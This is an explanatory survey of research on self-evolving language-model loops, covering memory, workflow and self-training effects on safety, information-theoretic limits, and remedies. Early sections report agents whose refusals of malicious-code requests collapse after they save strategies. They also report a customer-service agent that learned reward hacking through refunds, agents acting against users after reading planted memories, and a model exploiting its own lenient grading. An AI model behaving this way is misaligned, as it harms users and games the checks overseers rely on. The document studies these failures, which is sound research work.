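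Saved memories can weaken an agent's refusals even if its parameters never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters, work on software problems for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. It also solved 60% of a set of 50 software problems, up from 46%.

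Memories can also change what an agent tries to achieve. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings, and its safety score collapsed by round 60. The agent learned this reward hacking from its own records, without any training.

In the tool experiment, agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a second, where a security flaw in the tool would matter. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the 25 cases. This rate doesn't show a change over time, so it is weaker evidence that self-evolution made the agents worse.

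To test the workflow route, the researchers used software that searched for the most effective way to organize a coding task. After 20 rounds of search, the best workflow produced three solutions and picked one. The system's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step tended to pick the more detailed solutions, and malware is more harmful when it is more detailed.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. For memory and workflow, they added a sentence or two to the agent's instructions, and they gave the self-trained model extra training.

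| Route | Remedy | Before self-evolution | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (safe responses) | Training on 1,000 examples from an outside safety dataset | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (refusals) | Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (refusals) | Telling the final step to avoid unsafe solutions | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

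The two prompts recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Prompting worked better against malicious code hidden in tools from the internet, where telling one model to check for danger raised its rejection rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. People could write the instruction for the workflow remedy only after finding the step that caused the problem, which is the same limitation the Guide had in the Lean experiments.

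### Would human-written data do the same?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even without self-evolution. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can happen even when the people training the model don't intend it. To find out whether self-generated data does additional harm, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on puzzles it wrote itself and another on an equal amount of human-written puzzles, then compare the two copies' safety.

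Instead of making that comparison, Shao and colleagues collected the puzzles that an Absolute Zero model had solved correctly and trained a fresh copy of the 7B Coder model to imitate the solutions. Its HarmBench score fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the original reinforcement learning. They suggest that the pressure to improve at a task may be a main cause of the decline. The result shows that the training method matters, and that imitation, the more conventional method, did more damage. But both models learned from self-made data, so the result can't show whether human data would have been safer.

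In one memory experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand, making harmful shortcuts look successful. For example, the memories showed higher ratings for reassuring a medical patient than for sending the patient to hospital. With these memories, seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, but they never did so without them. An agent can therefore learn harmful behavior from records it didn't write.

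Self-generated data can improve safety when the training aims for it. In a matched comparison by López-Ávila and colleagues, replacing outside responses with checked responses from the model itself cut unnecessary refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained models on their own refusals and reports an average harm rate of 4.5%, compared with 11.5% on the same prompts for a method that opens its reasoning with a fixed sentence about safety. These results suggest that the content of the training matters more than who wrote it, but they don't show what happens when a model practises only mathematics or code, because these methods deliberately taught safe behaviour.

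### Experience that teaches an agent to act

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of memory, found the same weakening in every model it tested. The researchers, a different team from the one behind Absolute Zero, gave agents harmless tasks and stored what the agents learned. The team then gave the agents harmful tasks, along with the three most relevant memories at each step. The models' parameters stayed fixed.

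The share of harmful tasks that the agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. The average rise was 12 percentage points on BrowserART, which tests web browsing, 8 points on a set of household robot tasks and 3 points on a third benchmark. On BrowserART, GPT-4o went from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model at the start, went from 17% to 23%.

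In a second experiment, the agents kept adding memories as they worked, and the researchers tested their safety every 20 steps. Harmful behaviour rose quickly and then stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further and did not recover.

A longer prompt can by itself change how a model behaves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On BrowserART, the memories had raised the rate of harmful behaviour by 5 to 16 points in the five models they checked, while the extra instructions raised it by at most 3. This is good evidence that the content of the memories causes the change, but it doesn't show whether memories written by people would have the same effect.

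Changes in safety are also hard to measure over a long series of tasks. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) warns that unsafe behaviour can rise even in agents without memory, because later tasks differ from earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues largely avoid this problem by reusing the same benchmarks.

The researchers also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out a task but not when to stop. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had seemed safe before only because they couldn't produce a usable command.

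When the agents' memories included refusals of harmful tasks, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

### Isolated societies of agents

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that a society of agents can't stay safe while it keeps evolving in complete isolation. They measure safety by the KL divergence of a hypothetical ideal distribution of outputs, which reflects human values, from what the agents produce. In an isolated society, each round depends only on the one before, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, implies that the agents' information about the ideal can never increase. Rare safe behaviours may also be missing from a round's training data, in which case they tend to fade, as rare words do in model collapse.

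This argument doesn't prove that safety must decline, because information that can't increase can still stay constant. It also assumes that a behaviour becomes less likely whenever the data contains nothing similar to it. In their formal result, Wang and colleagues call decline the "typical" outcome, a weaker claim than the impossibility they announce in the abstract. A model may also make better use of the information it already has, as *ThinkSafe* did with models' own refusals, though people chose the training prompts.

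Wang and colleagues also ran two small systems built on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One used reinforcement learning, following the design of Dr. Zero, and the other stored summaries of conversations between agents. After each round, they tested the models on 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. In the reinforcement-learning system, the average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The system that stored summaries became vulnerable more slowly.

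Both systems also did worse on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the memory system declined faster. The questions stayed the same, so this is more direct evidence of factual drift than falling label accuracy. But the study describes no comparison group, such as the same model trained for 20 rounds on human data. The change in safety is also modest, because the attacks were already producing quite harmful responses at the start.

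The title refers to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wang and colleagues describe threads in which agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism or added details to a plan to destroy civilization. They don't measure how common such threads were or whether they became more common, so these examples illustrate the theory but don't test it.

### A preference for one's own answers

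A model that judges its own work can reinforce a bias even if every question is harmless. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that language models acting as evaluators recognize and favour their own text. Suppose a model revises its answers and keeps the version it scores higher, but adds a point for its usual style. An answer in that style that deserves 6.5 out of 10 then scores 7.5 and is kept over a differently written one that deserves 7. If the model trains on the answers it keeps, its usual style becomes more common, and the newly trained model judges the next round. This is a case of the amplification that iterated learning describes.

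The same preference can narrow a system's answers without any training. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. In each round of their simulations, a model used a set of web pages to answer a question ten times. It then expanded one or more of the answers into articles, which replaced some of the original pages or joined the pool that it searched. The questions, such as which video games are the best of all time, had no single right answer.

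Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended in collapse. For questions about products, places or people, collapse meant that all ten answers named exactly the same ones. For other questions, it meant that every pair of answers they compared said essentially the same thing. By their figures, about 8% of the simulations already met these definitions before the model had read any of its own writing. In the most realistic version, where the model's articles competed with the original pages in a search, about three quarters of the simulations still collapsed.

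The models' weights never changed, so retraining can't be the cause. The feedback comes through the documents the models are given, and a model given the original pages again would presumably recover its variety. In model collapse, by contrast, the loss of variety is in the parameters.

When the researchers replaced just one page with a self-written article, 23% of the questions about products, places or people had collapsed by the next round, compared with 29% when they replaced every page. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. The gap narrowed but remained large among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for relevance, organization and directness, where the models cited self-written articles 38.2% of the time and the original pages 13.3%.

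Druck and Smith can't tell whether the models favour their own style or simply agree with their own conclusions. They also haven't tested whether one model favours another's articles in the same way. Which answers survive seems partly random. In nine runs of a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, different names survived each time. In a run about video games, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start and in none by round 10.

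## Can a closed loop give a model anything new to learn?

A loop that receives nothing from outside can't teach a model new facts about the world, but it can help the model work out the consequences of what it already knows. The limit on facts follows from the data processing inequality, which is the basis of the Moltbook argument about isolated societies of agents. The inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information, and much of the disagreement about closed loops comes from this omission.

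### The no-new-information argument

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose a bridge opened in either 1931 or 1932, with equal odds, and a model reads one report of the year that has an 80% chance of being right. The report reduces the model's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so it gives the model 0.28 bits of information about the year.

The model can now write a thousand articles about the bridge and train on them. It may become certain of the date, but its chance of being right is still 80%, because everything it wrote came from the same report. It can also lose information. If it draws one date at random from its 80–20 belief and trains until it is certain of that date, its chance of being right falls to 68%, leaving about 0.10 bits of information about the date.

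Wang and colleagues, who compared self-evolving methods over fifteen rounds, apply this reasoning to closed loops in general. If neither the data generation nor the training uses any information about a target capability beyond what the model already contains, and all random choices are independent of the target, the mutual information between the model and the target can't rise from one round to the next. This holds whether the loop uses votes, confidence rewards or plain imitation. Correct answers or other data from outside the loop break the first condition and can add information.

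Like the Moltbook argument, this result doesn't predict a decline. It also applies only to facts that could have been otherwise. The bridge could have opened in either year, but the thousandth prime number has to be 7,919. Its entropy is zero, so by this measure a model that works it out has learned nothing. The result sets a firm limit on learning facts about the world but is of little use for judging what a model can learn about mathematics.

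### Does self-training have to make a model worse?

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argued for a stronger conclusion, that models inevitably degrade as they generate more of their own training data. In Zenil's version of the loop, a share α of each round's data is fresh and real, and the current model generates the rest. The next model imitates this mixture as closely as it can. If the imitation is perfect and α stays constant above zero, the model approaches the real distribution. With α at 10%, about 12% of the model's original difference from the real distribution remains after 20 rounds.

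Proving decline requires more assumptions. For α = 0, Zenil assumes that each training set is finite and that the model has enough capacity to reproduce it, including its gaps. Variety then falls on average, much as rare words disappear in model collapse. For α shrinking toward zero, Zenil assumes that every round adds some random error. The real data's influence weakens until the model's average wanders at random. By the same formula, a constant α of 10% would hold the variance of that average to about five times the variance of one round's error, and a constant 1% would hold it to about fifty times.

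These assumptions describe a model that imitates only its latest output. Turgeman and Tirer show by calculation that decline isn't inevitable if older data stays in the training set, even when no more real data arrives. Zenil's theorems also don't cover rewards. Zenil argues less formally that rewards fail too if the judge is a learned model or a crude rule, but exempts tasks where a formal system, such as the rules of a game, determines what is correct.

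Zenil dropped some of the original claims in a revision of the paper. The first version proposed a remedy, searching for short programs that could have produced the data, and claimed that this would move a model toward the truth whenever the data came from a computable process. Zenil now accepts that a short program may fit the data for the wrong reasons and needs an independent check.

The revision also includes a small experiment on closed loops, with 48 hidden rules that each generate a sequence of zeros and ones. The software started with eight known bits, chose a rule that fitted them, and then added one bit in each of 14 cycles.

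| Source of each added bit | Accuracy on a 64-bit continuation | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen rule's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the leading rules were least certain | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. In all three versions, the chosen rule always fitted every bit it had accepted, so internal consistency couldn't be used to tell which loop was learning. The closed version's failure follows almost directly from its setup, because a rule's own predictions can't contradict it. A model that trains on its own answers can have much the same problem.

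### What computation can add

Training can bring out knowledge that a model already has. Huang, Block and colleagues treat this gain as computational rather than statistical, so it doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality. Suppose a model can multiply 37 by 43 only if it writes out every step. It can train on the results of many such calculations until it answers 1,591 immediately. The model gains this ability even though the training adds no information about arithmetic.

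This works only if the steps are reliable. If a calculation takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, about a third of its results are wrong, and a closed loop has no independent way to remove them.

Zenil's revised paper tests the same idea. The software was given the first 16 bits of each sequence and had to predict the next 64. Those 16 bits stayed the same while the search gradually expanded to include longer rules. By the end, averaging over all the rules that fitted the bits gave 74.8% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. More computation therefore helped without more observations. However, the researchers had supplied the 11,250 candidate rules, and the true rule was always among them.

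Games are the best-known success of closed-loop training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero to show what standard information theory misses. Perfect play follows entirely from the rules, so by Shannon's measure a player who knows the rules has nothing left to learn. But the rules are short, while the trained network is large and plays better than any human. Working out perfect play from the rules would take an infeasible amount of computation. Self-play does a useful part of that computation and stores the results in the network.

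An unguided language model can do similar work on logic and arithmetic, but without the reliable judge that AlphaZero had in the rules.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested how much a model can learn from computation without any human-made training data. They began with two untrained networks, a generator and a learner. The generator wrote short programs, a computer ran them, and the learner practised predicting the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and every digital file is a string of bytes. The generator received a higher reward for output that would move the learner in the direction of its recent progress. The researchers rejected a reward for difficulty alone because a generator can make any output harder to predict by adding random bytes.

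With more computation, the learner steadily improved at predicting real text, images, speech and music, although it had trained on none of them. It improved much more slowly when trained on randomly chosen programs. By round 512, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence. Random choice would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one.

The loop had outside help, since a computer ran every program correctly and the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings. The models also had fewer than 25 million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment is good evidence that computation and a few fixed rules can produce skills that transfer to the real world.

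Those skills don't include knowledge of particular facts. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about one world. Self-play can generate endless examples of the shared patterns, but a model can learn when a bridge was built only through some contact with the world. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their method. They say its performance depends on the quality of the model that judges the answers when no true answers are available, and is also limited by human knowledge of the physical world. They expect that second limit to change only when AI systems can collect their own observations.

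### Structure and apparent noise

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for what a learner with limited computing time can get out of a set of data. It considers every model that the learner has time to run, and adds two quantities for each:

total = length of the model in bits + average surprise that remains in the data, in bits

The measure uses the model with the smallest total. That model's length is the data's epiplexity, or amount of learnable structure. The remaining surprise is the part of the data that looks random to this learner.

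Suppose the data is a million bits long. A model that treats every bit as a coin flip takes 100 bits to describe and leaves a million bits of surprise. A more elaborate model takes 50,000 bits to describe and leaves 700,000, for a lower total of 750,000. The data therefore has an epiplexity of 50,000 bits for a learner with enough time to run the elaborate model. A learner without that time is left with the coin-flip model, so the same data has an epiplexity of 100 bits and looks like noise.

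Computation can therefore create both apparent noise and structure. A secure random-number generator can stretch a 256-bit key into a million bits. Their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an efficient learner without the key, they contain almost a million bits of noise and almost no structure. By contrast, the simple rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, produce shapes that move and interact in regular ways. A learner that can't run the whole simulation can still learn how the shapes behave.

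Liu, Qi and colleagues use epiplexity to explain why loops stall. They argue that a stalled loop keeps producing data, but the data contains no new structure that the model can learn. Very easy questions contain little structure, and very hard ones look like noise to the current model. Useful questions lie between the two, in a range that shifts as the model improves.

A single model can still set itself useful questions when the same weights propose, solve and verify, because the three tasks require different amounts of computation. The proposer can easily multiply the primes 7,907 and 7,919 to get 62,615,533 and then ask for the factors. Finding them is much harder, but checking an answer takes one multiplication. If the primes had hundreds of digits, though, the solver would have no hope of finding them and would learn nothing from trying.

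R-Zero does not use this advantage, because it ignores the Challenger's own answers. Absolute Zero does when the Solver has to work backwards from a program's output to an input.

Liu and colleagues measured learnable structure in Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding task. They trained a model on the tasks and compared each token's surprisal (its improbability under the model, in bits) when first seen with its surprisal at the end of training. A token whose probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2 goes from 3 bits to 1, so it contributes 2 bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of surprisal before and after training, so it contributes nothing unless the model memorizes the result.

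In the first experiment, three Qwen models wrote the tasks. Tasks from Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, contained the most learnable structure, followed by those from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and then those from the 7-billion-parameter version. Tasks that involved writing a program from examples contained substantially more learnable structure than those that involved predicting an output or finding an input.

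As the size of the Solver studying the tasks increased, the measured structure rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain size, a model memorizes the data instead of learning its patterns. A simpler possible explanation is that larger Solvers already knew more of the patterns from pretraining and so had less left to learn.

The second experiment tracked the tasks over repeated rounds of self-play. Their learnable structure fluctuated widely instead of rising steadily, the Solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks narrowed to a few patterns.

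From this analysis, Liu and colleagues derive three conditions for lasting improvement:

- The roles must stay unequal but keep pace with each other. Proposing and checking should be easier than solving, and whenever the Solver improves, the proposer and verifier should improve with it.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or longer reasoning. Otherwise, richer data eventually looks like noise to it.
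- The loop must seek outside information that suits its current weaknesses, for example by searching for documents on topics where the Solver fails.

The experiments illustrate the problem but do not test these remedies, because Liu and colleagues did not build a system that meets all three conditions. They also caution that learnable structure may be useless for a given task, and that epiplexity is a new measure that has not been widely validated.

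*SCOPE* (2026) puts the condition about outside information into practice. A Challenger and a Judge read a document and use it to write a task and a marking guide, while the Solver sees only the task and has to search for what it needs. The marking guide must contain information from the document that the task doesn't reveal; formally, the mutual information between guide and document, given the task, must be above zero. This ensures that there is something for the Solver to find, but not that it is worth learning, since a guide based on the document's serial number would also meet the requirement.

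### Measuring what is new in a round

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler measure, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to that round's questions and answers. They use it to calculate the average surprise per token, first for the data it was fitted to and then for the next round's data:

gain in round t = average surprise of round t data − average surprise of round t − 1 data

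If the new data follows the same patterns as the old, the small model predicts both equally well and the gain is zero. A positive gain means the new data contains something the small model didn't predict.

To see what this measures, suppose the small model fits the old round exactly. Let p be the probability of a text in the old round and q its probability in the new one. The average surprise of the new data is the sum of q × log₂(1/p). Since 1/p equals 1/q times q/p, this sum splits into two parts. The sum of q × log₂(1/q) is the entropy of the new data, and the sum of q × log₂(q/p) is the KL divergence of the new data from the old. The average surprise of the old data is simply its own entropy. Subtracting it gives:

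gain = KL divergence of new from old + entropy of new − entropy of old

A real small model won't fit exactly. If the two rounds are identical, its errors affect both averages equally and cancel out, so the gain is still zero. But a gain of zero doesn't show that the rounds are identical. The table shows what happens when a Challenger writes four types of question in changing proportions.

| Old shares (%) | New shares (%) | KL divergence | Change in entropy | Gain |
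|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.64 bits | −0.64 bits | 0 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 0.09 bits | −0.51 bits | −0.42 bits |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 1.68 bits | 0 | 1.68 bits |

In the top row, the questions have narrowed sharply, but the gain is zero. All four types were equally likely in the old round, so each has a surprise of 2 bits, and any new mixture of them also averages 2 bits. Further narrowing makes the gain negative. Wang and colleagues recognize that contraction alone can make the gain negative.

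The bottom row shows the opposite error. The Challenger has switched from generating mostly one type of question to mostly another, yet the gain is large. If it switched back in the next round, the gain would again be 1.68 bits, because the measure compares each round only with the one before. R-Zero's Challenger did return to old questions in this way when it repeatedly generated questions about the letters of "MATHEMATICS".

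Learnable information gain also counts random noise as new. If ordinary text averages 2 bits of surprise per token, and a tenth of the next round's tokens are random characters at 12 bits each, the average rises to 3 bits and the gain is 1 bit. Epiplexity would count almost none of this noise as structure. An unfamiliar wrong answer also raises the gain, because the small model is used only to measure surprise, not accuracy. Despite its name, the metric measures how unexpected a round is compared with the previous one, even when some of the data can't or shouldn't be learned.

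### How well the measure gave warning

In the fifteen-round run of the vanilla loop, the gain reached zero in round 3 and then fluctuated around it, while accuracy peaked in round 4. Reward variance, entropy and the two measures of wording diversity gave no clear warning.

The same pattern appeared with five other methods. In all six runs, the gain first fell below a tenth of its round 1 value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table shows when the gain had stayed that low for two rounds in a row, and how much accuracy still rose afterwards.

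| Method | Second low round in a row | Accuracy peak | Later rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla loop | Round 4 | Round 4 | None |
| STaR | Round 6 | Round 9 | 0.56 points |
| SPIN | Round 6 | Round 7 | 0.94 points |
| Absolute Zero | Round 7 | Round 9 | 1.05 points |
| R-Zero | Round 8 | Round 9 | 0.88 points |
| R-Diverse | Round 7 | Round 8 | 1.55 points |

The five other methods kept improving a little after the gain had almost vanished, so a model can still benefit from more practice on familiar kinds of question even when the gain is low.

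The results for these five are also weaker evidence than they look. Their accuracy peaked between rounds 7 and 9, so a warning issued in round 6 of every run, regardless of the data, would also have come before every peak. The vanilla loop provides better evidence because both its gain and its accuracy turned much earlier. So do two other runs, one with a Llama model and one on programming tasks, where the warning came in rounds 4 and 5 and accuracy peaked one round later. But accuracy eventually fell in all eight runs, so they can't show how often the measure would give a false alarm in a loop that kept improving.

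Wang and colleagues checked whether superficial changes were affecting the measure. After they matched text lengths in neighbouring rounds and standardized the formatting, the stopping round stayed the same in 93.1% of trials. These controls don't address random content or a Challenger that switches between old topics. When a run moved from mathematics to programming but the small model remained fitted to mathematics, the warning came too late, two rounds after the peak. Refitting the small model to the first round of programming moved the warning to one round before the peak.

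### Why accuracy falls after the gain reaches zero

If a model trained on unfiltered samples of its own output, the expected change would be zero, leaving only sampling noise. But the sampling software usually excludes the least likely tokens, and the loop then filters the answers. Wang and colleagues argue that each further round, even one that brings nothing new, therefore concentrates the model's output on answers it already favors and makes correct but less common solutions rarer.

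Their measurements of the vanilla loop fit this explanation. They gave the model eight tries at each of 500 problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.64 to 1.41. A less accurate model produces fewer correct solutions, which explains some of this loss. But accuracy fell by about a third while the number of different correct solutions fell by nearly half, so the correct solutions had also become less varied.

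The vanilla loop graded its answers against the correct ones, so it had outside information in every round, but its accuracy still fell. A lack of outside information therefore can't fully explain the decline.

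## What keeps a loop improving, and for how long?

Some remedies for decline bring in something from outside the loop, such as human examples, documents or a program that checks answers. Others limit how much the model trains or change which samples it learns from. A remedy removes a cause of decline if it keeps the problem from building up, however long the loop runs. Otherwise it only delays the decline, though a long delay may be enough for some users. Researchers need long runs to tell whether a remedy removes a cause or only delays its effects, but they have tested most remedies in short runs.

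### Human examples

R-Few adds a small pool of questions and answers to R-Zero's loop. Yu and colleagues drew the pool at random from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 examples from the web. They used either 1% of the collection (about 2,320 examples) or 5% (about 11,600).

The Challenger's prompt for each question includes zero to five examples from the pool. With no examples, it works as in R-Zero and can explore freely, while a few examples tend to keep it closer to the human questions. The base model sometimes failed to follow its instructions when the prompt got longer, so the researchers first trained it briefly on the required format.

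The Solver trains on both self-written and human questions. It answers each one eight times, and the loop keeps the questions of medium difficulty. A majority vote still labels the self-written questions, while the human questions come with answers and count for more in the reward. The Challenger trains for five steps and the Solver for ten, and the cycle repeats until the Solver has trained for 100 steps.

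The table gives average scores on nine tests, five of mathematics and four of general reasoning.

| Method | Outside input | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,320 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
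| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole collection. R-Few's small lead over it at 8B depends on one test, the AMC. Without the AMC, General-Reasoner would be ahead by 0.1 points. R-Few's lead over R-Zero is more convincing, because Yu and colleagues trained both under the same conditions.

It is unclear how much of R-Few's gain comes from self-evolution. The Solver learns directly from human answers, and the main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the same 2,320 or 11,600 examples. If the 11,600 examples alone raised the 8B model's score to 55, the self-written questions would add less than two points. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues took the human examples from one subject at a time, and scores tended to rise most in that subject. They present this as a way to steer the loop, but ordinary training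 on the examples could have the same effect.

The description of the method is also inconsistent. The text describes an alignment term that encourages the Challenger to write questions similar to the human ones, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, but the reward formula and the step-by-step algorithm both omit it. If the researchers didn't use this term, the human examples influence the Challenger only through its prompt.

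The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, have a similar problem. Leaving the Challenger untrained lowered the 8B model's scores by 1.9 points in mathematics and 1.0 in general reasoning according to the text, but by 3.0 and 1.5 according to the table. The figures in the text match the table's row for skipping the format training, so they may come from the wrong row. Even with the larger losses, the version with an untrained Challenger scored 68.0 and 37.4, slightly above R-Zero's 67.6 and 36.3. Training the Challenger may therefore matter less than giving the loop some human data.

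R-Few probably delays decline without removing its causes. Yu and colleagues say that it delays R-Zero's plateau. The human answers stay fixed, which should help, since Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels prevented collapse. But the answers to the self-written questions still come from a vote, so wrong answers can reinforce themselves. Question length and variety stayed stable throughout training, but 100 steps are too few to rule out a later fall.

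### Documents

SPICE labels each question with an answer taken from a document rather than from the Solver's votes, so the Solver can't change a label by becoming more confident in a wrong answer. The documents also keep giving the Challenger new material, so its questions don't depend only on what the model already knows.

The Challenger's reward is also more forgiving than R-Zero's. In the formula that Yu and colleagues give, a valid question earns:

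reward = e^(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02)

If v is the variance of right and wrong answers, then v = p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The reward then peaks at 1 when p is one half and is still about 0.82 when p is three quarters, where R-Zero's reward would be 0.5. This reward therefore creates less pressure than R-Zero's to find questions that split the Solver's answers exactly in half.

SPICE scored higher than R-Few on the 4B model and between R-Few's two versions on the 8B model. On the 8B model, it beat both versions on the broad tests MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and BBEH, but the 5% version of R-Few did better on every mathematics test. This difference may reflect the material each system learned from. The comparison is only rough, because Yu and colleagues took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from the SPICE paper instead of running those methods themselves.

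Two causes of decline remain. The model can still misread a passage, and its reading could get worse because the Challenger keeps training. The supply of documents is also finite, although a collection is much easier to expand than a model's own knowledge. Final scores can't show how soon either problem would matter.

### Programs that check answers

In Absolute Zero, Python checks every answer, so wrong labels can't accumulate. But this doesn't ensure that the puzzles are useful. The proposer could keep writing minor variations of its trivial starting program, from which the solver would learn nothing. The proposer earns no reward for puzzles that the solver always solves, but it can still earn one for puzzles that are hard for an uninteresting reason, such as a very long sum that the solver sometimes gets wrong.

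The Lean experiments showed the same weakness with useless theorems. Liu, Qi and colleagues saw the proposer's tasks become less varied in a loop like Absolute Zero's.

Absolute Zero lost 6.69 points after its peak in the fifteen-round comparison by Wang and colleagues, but this isn't clear evidence against checking answers by running code. They say they ran every method with their own method's verifier, which extracts an answer and compares it with a label, so it is unclear whether Python was still checking the answers.

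A reliable checker doesn't guarantee the largest gains. In Yu and colleagues' table, Absolute Zero scores about a point below R-Zero at both model sizes, even though R-Zero learns from many wrong labels. Absolute Zero practises only programming, while the tests cover mathematics and general reasoning.

### When the model checks its own work

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 97 from 25, 4 and 3. Finding 25 × 4 − 3 may take several attempts, but checking it takes one short calculation.

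He and colleagues used this puzzle to test whether a model can supply its own reward by checking its work. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. They had each model write a solution, then prompted it again to judge whether the solution was correct.

The paper calls the model's own verdict the reward used during training, but it also says that a program with access to the true result computed the reward scores. Most likely, the model's verdict was the training reward, and the program measured how often that verdict was right. If the program had supplied the training reward, the test would have been the same as the separate run with true rewards, and wrong verdicts could not have affected what the model learned.

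On that reading, the results are encouraging. Both models solved more puzzles than they did when trained to be confident in their outputs. Around step 200, the accuracy of the self-assigned reward dropped as the model began to exploit its own lenient grading. That accuracy later recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. An accuracy just above 50% would still mean many wrong verdicts.

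Success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two checking prompts. A version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from over 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it relies on checking being easier than solving. But the model does the checking, so the result is less independent than one from Python. The method should work best where the model can check each step mechanically, as in arithmetic.

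### What is self-generated in Ring-Zero?

Models can improve for much longer when they train on true answers. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, more than 100 times the size of the largest models in the R-Zero experiments. They describe the process as self-iterative and free of human-annotated data, which could suggest that the model learned without outside answers.

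The description applies only to the reasoning. The model wrote all its own worked solutions, with no human solutions to imitate, but its questions came from a dataset and its reward depended on reference answers. At first, software used fixed rules to compare the model's answers with the reference answers. On harder problems, where a correct answer can take many forms, a separate Qwen model compared them.

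Between two stages of reinforcement learning, Ring-Zero sampled several solutions to each question and kept the shortest correct one. The model removed any parts it classified as redundant, and Ring-Zero then retrained the original base model on the edited solutions. The text in this step also came from the model, but identifying a correct solution requires an answer from outside the model, so Ring-Zero is closer to STaR than to R-Zero.

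In the first stage, the model trained for 3,600 steps and reached 83.3% on the 2025 AIME. Retraining on the shortened solutions raised its score to 87.3%, and the second stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 91.6%. A smaller version with 104 billion parameters reached 63.5% after 5,200 steps of the first stage. The researchers also gave the larger model new, harder questions from outside after 2,800 steps.

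Tang and colleagues also tracked whether at least one of 1,024 samples was correct. This measure rose early and then levelled off, while the accuracy of single answers kept rising. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening. A model can therefore keep giving better single answers long after the range of problems it can solve has stopped growing.

Their experiments on the smaller version also show that training can collapse for a reason unrelated to wrong labels. One program generated the answers and another calculated the updates, and rounding differences made them assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Without a correction, these differences grew until training collapsed within about 800 steps. Removing the KL penalty also caused a collapse.

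A self-evolving loop could fail in the same way, so running the same software with true answers is a useful comparison. When Shafayat and colleagues did this, their model kept improving, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the collapse they saw under voting.

### Training on fewer questions

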